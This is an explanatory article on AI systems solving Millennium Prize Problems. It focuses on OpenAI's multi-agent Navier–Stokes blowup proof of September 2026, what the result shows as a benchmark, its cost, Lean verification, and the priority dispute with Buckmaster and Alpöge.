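# The Millennium Prize Problems as a Test of AI: What Solving Them Shows and How Public Attention Fades

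## The seven problems and how a benchmark differs from a milestone

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI), a private foundation, offers one million US dollars each. CMI announced them in Paris on 24 May 2000 and set no time limit. Over the next quarter-century, mathematicians solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026, an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic used that company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. How much these results show about the AI systems depends on what kind of test a famous open problem is.

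### What the problems ask

CMI's founding scientific board (Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten) chose the seven problems after consulting other mathematicians. David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 problems in 1900 to shape future research. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* (2005), the board had the more modest aim of recording the hardest questions that mathematicians were already struggling with. The oldest of the seven dates from 1859 and the most recent from 1971.

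According to the Poincaré conjecture, a finite three-dimensional shape with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, however distorted, if every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the shape. On the surface of a doughnut, by contrast, a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

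The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about elliptic curves, which are cubic equations in two variables. It links the number of independent rational solutions of such an equation to the behaviour of an associated function at a single point. According to the Hodge conjecture, certain topological features of shapes defined by systems of algebraic equations always come from smaller shapes that are also defined by algebraic equations. The Yang–Mills problem comes from particle physics and has two parts. A solver must rigorously construct a certain type of quantum theory, then prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The first part can be solved without the second, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists an AI-generated construction for it, with the mass gap still unproved.

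The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It involves the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to the complex numbers and derived a formula for the number of primes up to any limit. The formula depends on the function's zeros, the points where its value is 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

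The number theorist Bombieri, in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, the official description of the problem, gives an equivalent claim about primes. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x, be the classical estimate of that number. The hypothesis is true exactly when

π(x) = Li(x) + O(√x log x),

that is, when the error of the estimate stays below some constant times √x log x. For x equal to one trillion, √x log x is about 28 million, while the primes to count number about 38 billion. Mathematicians had checked by computer that the first 1.5 billion nontrivial zeros lie where they should, and had proved it for more than 40% of all of them. Neither fact excludes a stray zero further out.

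The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's law of motion to an incompressible fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as gravity. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth. It must in two dimensions, but in three dimensions mathematicians could prove this only for small initial velocities or for a short time after the start. Beyond that, nobody could rule out a "blowup", when the velocity grows without bound.

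*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, lists four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. Statement A is that every smooth initial flow in infinite space, with no outside force, continues forever as a smooth flow of bounded energy. Statement B is the same for flows that repeat periodically in space. Statement C is that flows in infinite space can break down, meaning that no such solution exists for some smooth initial flow and some smooth outside force. Statement D is the periodic version of C. C and D are not the exact opposites of A and B, because they allow an outside force. A proof of C that relies on a force therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. OpenAI's model proved C and D with a force, which is enough under the official wording.

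### When Clay counts a problem as solved

After OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute restated its reasons for the prizes in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). The prizes are meant to make the public aware that the frontier of mathematics is open and full of unsolved problems, to emphasize the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognize achievements of historic magnitude. The stated reasons do not include measuring the ability of whoever finds a proof.

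The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that CMI accepts on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, before CMI decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The two years start at publication, so a proof from the autumn of 2026 cannot earn a prize until the autumn of 2028 at the earliest.

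The rules also require CMI to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. CMI may name the earlier authors in the citation or give them part of the award. The possible recipients are persons and their heirs, and the rules have no clause about machines.

Only the Poincaré conjecture has gone through the whole process. Grigoriy Perelman posted his proof online in three parts between November 2002 and July 2003. He used the Ricci flow, an equation Richard Hamilton had introduced to geometry in 1982, which smooths out the curvature of a shape much as heat evens out in a metal bar. Hamilton's programme had stalled on singularities, places where the shape pinches off. Perelman worked out what these singularities look like, so that they could be cut out and the flow continued, and he showed that they cannot accumulate so quickly that the method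 fails. Several teams then spent years writing out and checking his terse argument (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2010). The institute awarded him the prize on 18 March 2010, more than seven years after the first preprint.

Perelman never published his proof in a refereed journal. Ramachandran (2010), in *Award for Russian mathematician for solving Poincaré Conjecture*, reported that CMI changed its formal requirement for him because mathematicians felt the proof had been checked well beyond ordinary peer review. Perelman then declined the money. According to CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman*, he told a Russian news agency that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's. So in the one completed case, mathematicians reached a firm verdict on the proof, but the winner rejected the division of credit.

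### Why developers turned to open problems

Perelman's proof was a milestone. A milestone is a single achievement, often named in advance, that someone either reaches or does not, and that can be reached first only once. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, run under stated conditions and scored by a stated rule, that people use to compare systems. AI developers long relied on benchmarks to measure mathematical ability, but the benchmarks kept reaching saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that people can no longer use the benchmark to compare them.

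The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* traces how AI performance on mathematics tests has risen. When MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, appeared in 2021, leading models got about 5% right and computer science PhD students about 40%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems from the same year as MATH, was a useful benchmark for little more than two years. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students, AI systems performed at silver-medal level in 2024 and gold-medal level in 2025.

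The research organization Epoch AI built FrontierMath to last longer. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, and in November 2024 the leading models solved fewer than 2%. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that each condense weeks of research by a professor or postdoc into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch warned that some problems might resist AI for decades. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

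The first and last scores in that climb come from slightly different versions of the test. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and after an audit Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and dropped 7, which left 43. Wrong answer keys may well have lowered earlier scores, but 19 faulty problems out of 50 cannot explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

Open problems seemed like a better test, partly because they have no answer key to leak. Any benchmark whose answers exist somewhere is at risk of contamination, which means that a solution, or useful parts of one, was in what a system was trained on or could read. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the Tier 4 problems. There is no sign that this helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had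 held back. Still, Epoch had to run that comparison to find out, and a problem that nobody has solved needs no such check.

The problems were also attractive because mathematicians expected them to require new ideas. Fefferman wrote that standard methods appeared inadequate for Navier–Stokes, and Bombieri thought that the Riemann hypothesis might require "entirely new ideas". As late as May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that he had no good idea how to begin, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis.

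These were forecasts of difficulty by people who had not seen a proof, and such forecasts can be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. If a problem was open for 167 years, that is good evidence that its solution is not obvious, but weaker evidence about what it took to find it.

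### The seven problems as a benchmark

The seven problems make a poor benchmark in nearly every respect. First, there are too few. With Poincaré settled, six remained, so each success moves the score by almost 17 percentage points. If one system had solved two of the six, and the six were a random sample of equally hard problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such problems would still run from about 4% to 78%. In fact, two different companies' systems solved one each, and nobody picked the problems at random.

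The test also cannot be repeated. Once a proof is public, later models can learn it, so a second system that produces one has shown much less. Even before then, a single success doesn't show how reliable a system is. Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several times on problems from their own benchmark, which consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. The model resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in only one of three, but an announcement that it had resolved either one would not have revealed this difference.

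The Millennium problems' difficulty also makes them a weak benchmark. FrontierMath's tiers run from hard undergraduate exercises to research problems, so a weak system scores something and a better one scores more. The Millennium problems have no easier tier, and every AI system before 2026 scored zero on them despite enormous differences in ability. Anyone who watched only this list would have seen no progress and then a sudden leap.

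The lack of common conditions is the biggest obstacle to using the Millennium problems as a benchmark. CMI's rules put no limit on computing power, human help or the number of failed attempts. A mathematics prize doesn't need these limits, but a comparison of AI systems needs all three. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that developers announce successes but not failures, that costs and human guidance often go unreported, and that it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Such announcements leave out the denominator, which is all the problems attempted, including failures and abandoned attempts. In the Erdős benchmark, every model gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with $300, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help, and every result counts. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other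 models resolved none.

The seven problems work well as a benchmark only in the secrecy of their answers, and even this advantage is limited. No model could have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed, but it could have read a century and a half of partial results, just as Perelman could draw on Hamilton's papers to prove the Poincaré conjecture.

MillenniumPrizeProblemBench scored models on synthetic tasks that imitate the seven problems. This fixes the practical defects, since designers can write any number of tasks, at any level, and run them again. But it is a different test. To score a synthetic task automatically, its designer needs an answer or a checking rule in advance, whereas the difficulty of the original problems was that nobody knew whether a workable approach existed. A model can be excellent at calculations with the zeta function and still be unable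 to prove a result about all of its zeros. Performance on the two kinds of task can differ widely. The model that scored 97.6% on Tier 4, where the answers were known, scored 3% on the open Erdős conjectures. Part of that gap comes from the small budget, and part from the requirement to write every proof in a form that a computer can check.

### How Lean works, and what it cannot check

Without an answer key, someone has to judge the proof itself. Human judges are slow and expensive. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on research problems with known solutions. For its October 2026 round, thirty experts met for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten questions. The alternative is formal verification, in which a computer checks that a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem.

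The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem as a precise statement, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then writes the proof. A core program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", but this adds an axiom that a checker can detect. The Erdős benchmark uses a stricter checker called Comparator, which compiles each submission in isolation, confirms that it proves the benchmark's exact statement from Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel and the checker, though these are the same for every proof.

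Writing a proof in Lean can take enormous effort. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone writes the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and forgets to exclude the trivial zeros. The statement is then false, because of the zero at −2, and Lean would accept a short, valid disproof that has no bearing on Riemann's question. Real cases are subtler. One Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. As Adamczewski and Bloom note, an AI system disproved the problem under one reading and proved it under another,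 while a third reading remains open. No program can decide which of these Erdős had in mind, so a person who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the statement line by line. That is far less work than reading the proof, but it does not always happen promptly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

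## OpenAI's attempt on every open Millennium problem, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems at once. By 5 September it had solved one of them. Most of what outsiders know about the run comes from OpenAI, mainly from *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published with the proof on 8 September. The account is short but gives enough detail to treat the run as an experiment and ask what it measured.

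### The set-up

OpenAI started training the model on 28 August and was still training it when the run began. The company described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong in that form, but it and the model's unusually good recent results on internal benchmarks persuaded them to try the model on every open Millennium problem and on "a few other high-impact problems", most of which OpenAI has not named.

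The model ran as a large number of agents. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and choosing what to do next. These agents could run code and read stored copies of web pages, including published literature. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other.

Different groups received different versions of the same problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on statements A and B, which say that smooth flows last forever, and others on C and D, which say that flows can break down. OpenAI had enough computing power to pursue both possibilities, whereas a mathematician usually has to pick one and may lose years trying to prove something false.

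### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI also gave the agents some problems that it called "easier". One was the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p,  div u = 0.

Viscosity evens out differences in velocity, so a blowup should be easier to produce in a fluid without it. Even so, mathematicians had proved blowup only for fluids with a wall around them, an initial flow that was not quite smooth, or an outside force acting on them. Nearly 100 agents worked on the question for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow in infinite space can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the result surprised them.

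The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* builds the flow in stages. Each stage begins with a smooth "parent" flow and adds a small, tightly localized wave. Neighbouring layers of the parent flow move at different speeds, and this shear makes the wave grow exponentially. Once the wave is large enough, it provides a stronger shear on a smaller scale, which amplifies the next wave. The stages follow each other faster and faster, so infinitely many fit before some finite time T, and the steepest velocity gradient grows without bound.

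That gives a sequence of flows, but the theorem requires a single one, so the proof starts all the waves together at time zero, each so small that their infinite sum is still smooth. If the flow from this starting point remained smooth past T, it would have to stay close to the flows from the successive stages. No smooth flow can do that, because the gradients of those flows grow without bound.

The Euler proof led OpenAI's researchers to consider Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler proof into the agents' prompts. For a while they encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Then they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and share them among the groups. The group that eventually succeeded had received this kind of guidance and consisted of about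 10,000 agents running at once. During the run, the researchers replaced the model with a further-trained version.

The agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. If the Euler group started along with the rest, the agents had the Euler proof for at most 38 of those 88 hours, and the other five Millennium problems had their full share of agents for only about two days.

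OpenAI's staff made few but important decisions. They added Euler to the list, took its solution as a signal, moved the agents and pooled the results. According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results, which suggests that the staff steered the search without supplying the mathematics.

### What the run cost

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. The totals for all the problems were 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens, so Navier–Stokes took about 43% of the tokens. OpenAI does not break down the remaining 170 billion. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens per message on Navier–Stokes, so most of what they wrote was private working rather than messages to each other.

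Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* also said the cost was probably in the millions, because so many agents need a lot of electricity. The highest estimate is from the software developer Simon Willison, who calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that 300 billion output tokens would cost a customer $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

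Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between a retail price and what OpenAI pays to run its own machines. Willison's figure could also be too low, since it leaves out the text that the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. None of the estimates includes the cost of training. By every estimate, OpenAI spent more than the $1 million prize, which it does not intend to claim.

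The Erdős benchmark allows 72 hours and $300 for each conjecture. The Navier–Stokes proof took only slightly longer, but at Willison's price it cost about 20,000 times as much. The extra money let OpenAI run thousands of agents on different ideas at the same time, and the researchers could keep whatever worked.

### What the agents proved

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force can make the velocity of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as time approaches 1, while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts within a bounded region and for a limited time. The result establishes statement C. Because all the motion takes place in a bounded region, the same flow also fits inside a periodic box, which establishes statement D.

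The outside force can make the problem look trivial. Take any flow u and pressure p, with a blowup if you like, calculate

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p,

and declare f to be the outside force. The Navier–Stokes equation then holds automatically. But f will normally blow up as well, and it is no discovery that an infinite push produces an infinite speed. Individual terms on the right-hand side do become infinite at the singularity. The difficulty is to choose a flow for which they cancel so precisely that f and all its derivatives stay finite.

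The flow that the agents found has a spinning column of fluid at its centre. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and speeds up, because it carries its angular momentum to a smaller radius. It then escapes up and down along the axis, which makes room for more. Let τ be the time left until the singularity, and h a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. The column's radius shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its height in proportion to τ^(1/2−h), while its speed grows in proportion to τ^(−1/2−h). The volume goes as the radius squared times the height, which is τ^(3/2−h). The kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared:

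τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h).

This tends to zero as τ does. For example, with h = 0.005, when τ falls to a millionth of its earlier value, the speed rises about 1,000-fold and the column's energy drops about 800-fold. The speed can grow without bound while the energy stays bounded because so little fluid moves that fast.

The hard part is joining the column to the calmer flow outside it. Momentum does not balance in the ring where the two meet, and any outside force that made up the difference directly would become infinite. So the proof adds pulses, small ripples running all the way around the ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the shear in the ring amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but it still transports momentum on average. For example, fluid that moves outwards while spinning faster than its surroundings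 carries angular momentum outwards, and fluid that moves inwards while spinning more slowly has the same effect. The agents combined two families of pulses, which carry angular and vertical momentum in different proportions, to supply exactly the missing transport. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth.

None of this affects aircraft design or weather forecasts. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. In *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, Freiberger (2026) points out that the practical uses of the equations lie outside the conditions in which they break down.

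Hansen (2026) objects in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a successful check in Lean does not verify the written proof. That may be right, but a Lean proof of the correct statement establishes the theorem whatever the paper contains.

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai have since worked through the written argument, producing first a two-part exposition and then a self-contained new version. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) replaces an infinite series of corrections to the background flow with a finite construction. It also proves that the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start. The method does not reduce the force to zero.

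### The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told the magazine that they were the heroes of the story. The reliance on their work is easy to confirm for the Euler proof, but it is true in a looser sense for Navier–Stokes.

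In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely Euler blowup in a cylinder, and simulation then became the main way to attack such problems. Martínez-Zoroa, who wrote his 2021 dissertation under Córdoba, went back to pen-and-paper analysis. The pair build a solution from infinitely many layers. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the force. Suppose that a smooth flow u_lo solves the equation with a smooth force f_lo. Now add a rapidly oscillating correction u_hi, chosen so that

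N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) ≈ 0.

The left-hand side is the additional force the correction requires, which is tiny even though the correction may be large. Repeating this with ever faster oscillations may make the flow singular in the limit while the total force remains harmless.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not make the total force smooth enough. In their Euler result, the force had slightly less than one and a half derivatives, as OpenAI notes in the Euler paper, whereas a smooth force has infinitely many. They came closer with the porous-medium equation, a simpler model of fluid seeping through a material such as sand. According to Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, they found a blowup in that equation with a force that was smooth in space, though not in time. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts that, with Zheng, they also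 found a blowup in a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker viscosity, but again only with a rough force.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI heavily to try to close this gap. On 7 September, the evening before OpenAI's announcement, they released blowups with fully smooth forces for the porous-medium equation, the Euler equations and a third model. Tao, unaware that OpenAI's agents had found a Navier–Stokes blowup two days earlier, wrote within hours that one now looked "very feasible" in the near future.

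OpenAI's Euler proof belongs to this line of work. Each layer amplifies the next, and the paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa repeatedly, once for this mechanism. The agents went further by removing the force for a completely smooth initial flow.

The Navier–Stokes proof is less closely related to the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and none of the 16 works it cites is by either of them. Its singularity comes from the collapsing column, while theirs comes from the cascade of layers. In their method, as Tao (2026) summarized it on Mastodon, the large-scale flow amplifies the small waves, which hardly affect it in return. In OpenAI's proof, the small waves are pulses that must affect the larger flow to repair its momentum balance. OpenAI connects this use of oscillations with work on the Euler equations by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi.

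The two constructions share an overall plan, which is to allow an outside force and let the shear of a large flow amplify small waves at finer and finer scales. They are also directly linked, because the agents that solved Navier–Stokes had the Euler proof in their prompts. A missing citation is weak evidence about where an idea came from, especially when the agents could read much of the literature and OpenAI's account does not list what they read. Still, the comparison suggests that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa showed which approach could work, and that the agents found a good part of the final steps elsewhere.

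### The stronger result of November

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a fluid can break down even if nothing pushes it, a question OpenAI's theorem had left open. They again used AI heavily, and their proof comes with a Lean version.

An unforced blowup in infinite space is stronger than what OpenAI proved. It implies statement C, because a force of zero counts as smooth, and it also refutes statement A, which OpenAI's proof does not.

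The November flow differs from OpenAI's vortex in how it blows up, as well as in having no force. Lei and Ren classify the November blowup, which gives the stronger theorem, as Type I. This means that the top speed grows no faster than a constant times τ^(−1/2), the rate that the scaling of the equations suggests. They classify the blowup in OpenAI's vortex as Type II because its speed grows slightly faster than that.

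The methods also differ. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster first used a computer to construct an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar. Such a flow changes as it shrinks, but at regular steps it returns to the same pattern, smaller and faster. Earlier theorems exclude, under broad conditions, a blowup that keeps exactly the same shape. They then proved that a true solution exists close to the approximate one. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result but says the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

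Two different routes to a blowup succeeded within eleven weeks, after decades in which none had. AI may explain this, or the problem may already have been close to a solution. The second possibility affects how much we can infer about OpenAI's model from its run.

### One success in six

The system attempted six Millennium problems and solved one, a success rate of 17%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. At the lower limit, the system would have only a 2.5% chance of solving at least one of the six problems, and at the upper limit, only a 2.5% chance of solving no more than one. The result is compatible with any true success rate in that range, including one such problem in 200 or three in five.

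Even this interval overstates what the data show, because it rests on two false assumptions: that the six problems are a random sample of some larger class, and that each received a full and equal attempt.

A month before the run, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* reported that researchers had started to name Navier–Stokes as the Millennium problem most likely to be solved next, though experts had once told the same journalist that it was centuries out of reach. Nobody was making similar forecasts about the Hodge conjecture. Not everyone was optimistic about Navier–Stokes, and Vlad Vicol of New York University and two colleagues had just proved that a large class of Euler blowups would not persist once viscosity was added. The system succeeded on the problem where human work had recently advanced the most, so its success rate there is a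 poor guide to its chances on the other five.

Those five attempts were also incomplete. OpenAI moved agents from them to Navier–Stokes as soon as the Euler result made that problem look promising, and it has not said how many agents stayed behind. Failing to finish in about two days does not show that the system could not solve the other five. Because Navier–Stokes received more than its share of agents, one in six does not measure how often the system would succeed if it divided its resources equally among the problems, or if it could put 10,000 agents on each.

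The denominator is also uncertain in other ways. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that it tried all six problems. But the run also included other high-impact problems and some "easier" ones, and OpenAI's account gives no results for these except Euler. The announcement itself is also subject to selection, because OpenAI would have had little reason to publish an account if all six attempts had failed.

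The run also doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Thousands of copies of a new model had a fresh Euler proof to build on, and people redirected the search halfway through. GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded with the same number of agents and the same Euler proof, and the new model might have failed without that proof. OpenAI could still test this with saved models and a copy of the internet from before September, but its account contains no such comparison. OpenAI also concedes that it cannot rule out a small contribution from de-identified data on Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products, which is part of the dispute over credit.

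All these objections concern rates and causes. The run was much better suited to testing whether an AI system could solve a problem of this rank at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. Luck is not a serious alternative explanation, since a proof of more than 160 pages in which the singular terms have to cancel at every order can't be guessed the way a numerical answer can. Luck could still have decided which group found a workable idea first, or how long the search took. The system proved statements C and D in less than four days, using the published literature, about 130 billion tokens, a solution to a related problem and occasional direction from people.

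## The race for priority on Navier–Stokes and what drives companies to famous problems

OpenAI started its run because of a rumour that grew out of the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two mathematicians had spent a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster and OpenAI each published an account of what followed. The accounts match on most of the dates but differ on what OpenAI wanted from the pair before the announcements, and neither settles whether the pair's unpublished drafts helped to train OpenAI's model.

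### A year of work and a week of rumours

Buckmaster took up the forcing method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa about a year before the announcements, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He and Alpöge used Claude and Codex, running Codex mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, as Willison noted. Both men said the collaboration was personal and did not involve Anthropic, and Buckmaster paid for the tools from his research funds.

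Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they found a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. By 22 August they had verified it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster, in his published account, called the first machine-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. The two began rewriting it for human readers.

News of the pair's work got out before they had finished. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to find the origin of the rumour. *The Navier-Stokes Week*, eChai Ventures' compilation of posts from those days, reproduces his notes. Every version he could trace led back to an OpenAI employee. In the original version, Claude had proved both the Hodge conjecture and the smoothness of Navier–Stokes flows. But the pair had solved neither problem, the work was not Anthropic's, and their result was a breakdown of smoothness in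 a different equation.

The best-known version came from Andrew Curran, who writes about AI. He predicted that Anthropic would announce before its initial public offering that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. The post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend, though Curran later said he had no independent information. It cannot have prompted OpenAI's run, because the agents started on 1 September and Glazer places the post after 3 September.

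OpenAI's agents had been running for two days when Buckmaster, by his own account, wrote to a mathematician at the company on 3 September to explain that the work was private and that he and Alpöge would publish it soon. The mathematician replied the same day, asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster proposed to talk the following week.

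### Two accounts of 6 September

OpenAI finished verifying its Navier–Stokes proof on 6 September and asked to speak to Buckmaster that day. According to OpenAI, its staff still believed, because of the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. The staff offered to publish at the same time, to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement, and to show them all the prompts.

Buckmaster remembers a less generous offer. He spoke twice by phone, without Alpöge, to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and another OpenAI employee. He says they proposed either that he and Alpöge publish their Euler result and OpenAI publish Navier–Stokes a day later, or that Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. He also says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic.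 When Buckmaster threatened to go public, the answer was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as its headline.

Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Alpöge later added that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he left the paper, but he was describing a conversation he had overheard, and nobody else has confirmed it. Without a recording, outsiders cannot settle who said what. In its written account, OpenAI confirms that it offered to share credit, but neither mentions nor denies a condition about Alpöge.

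Buckmaster posted the pair's three papers and his account of the calls at 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September. OpenAI announced its proof the next day. The pair had wanted several more weeks for rewriting, and Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

OpenAI recognized the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself. The dates support that division, because when the pair published, they had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, while OpenAI had a verified proof of the official statement.

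### Whether the drafts reached the model

The more serious question is whether OpenAI's new model had learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, all of which they had put into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had seen those sessions and was told that it did not look up user data. He says he then asked about training and got no answer. He also pointed out publicly that OpenAI had started to train the model on 28 August, after the pair's breakthrough. But in his original statement he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

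On 8 September, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". Bubeck told a press briefing that day that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

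A day later, OpenAI went further and told the New York Times it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement.

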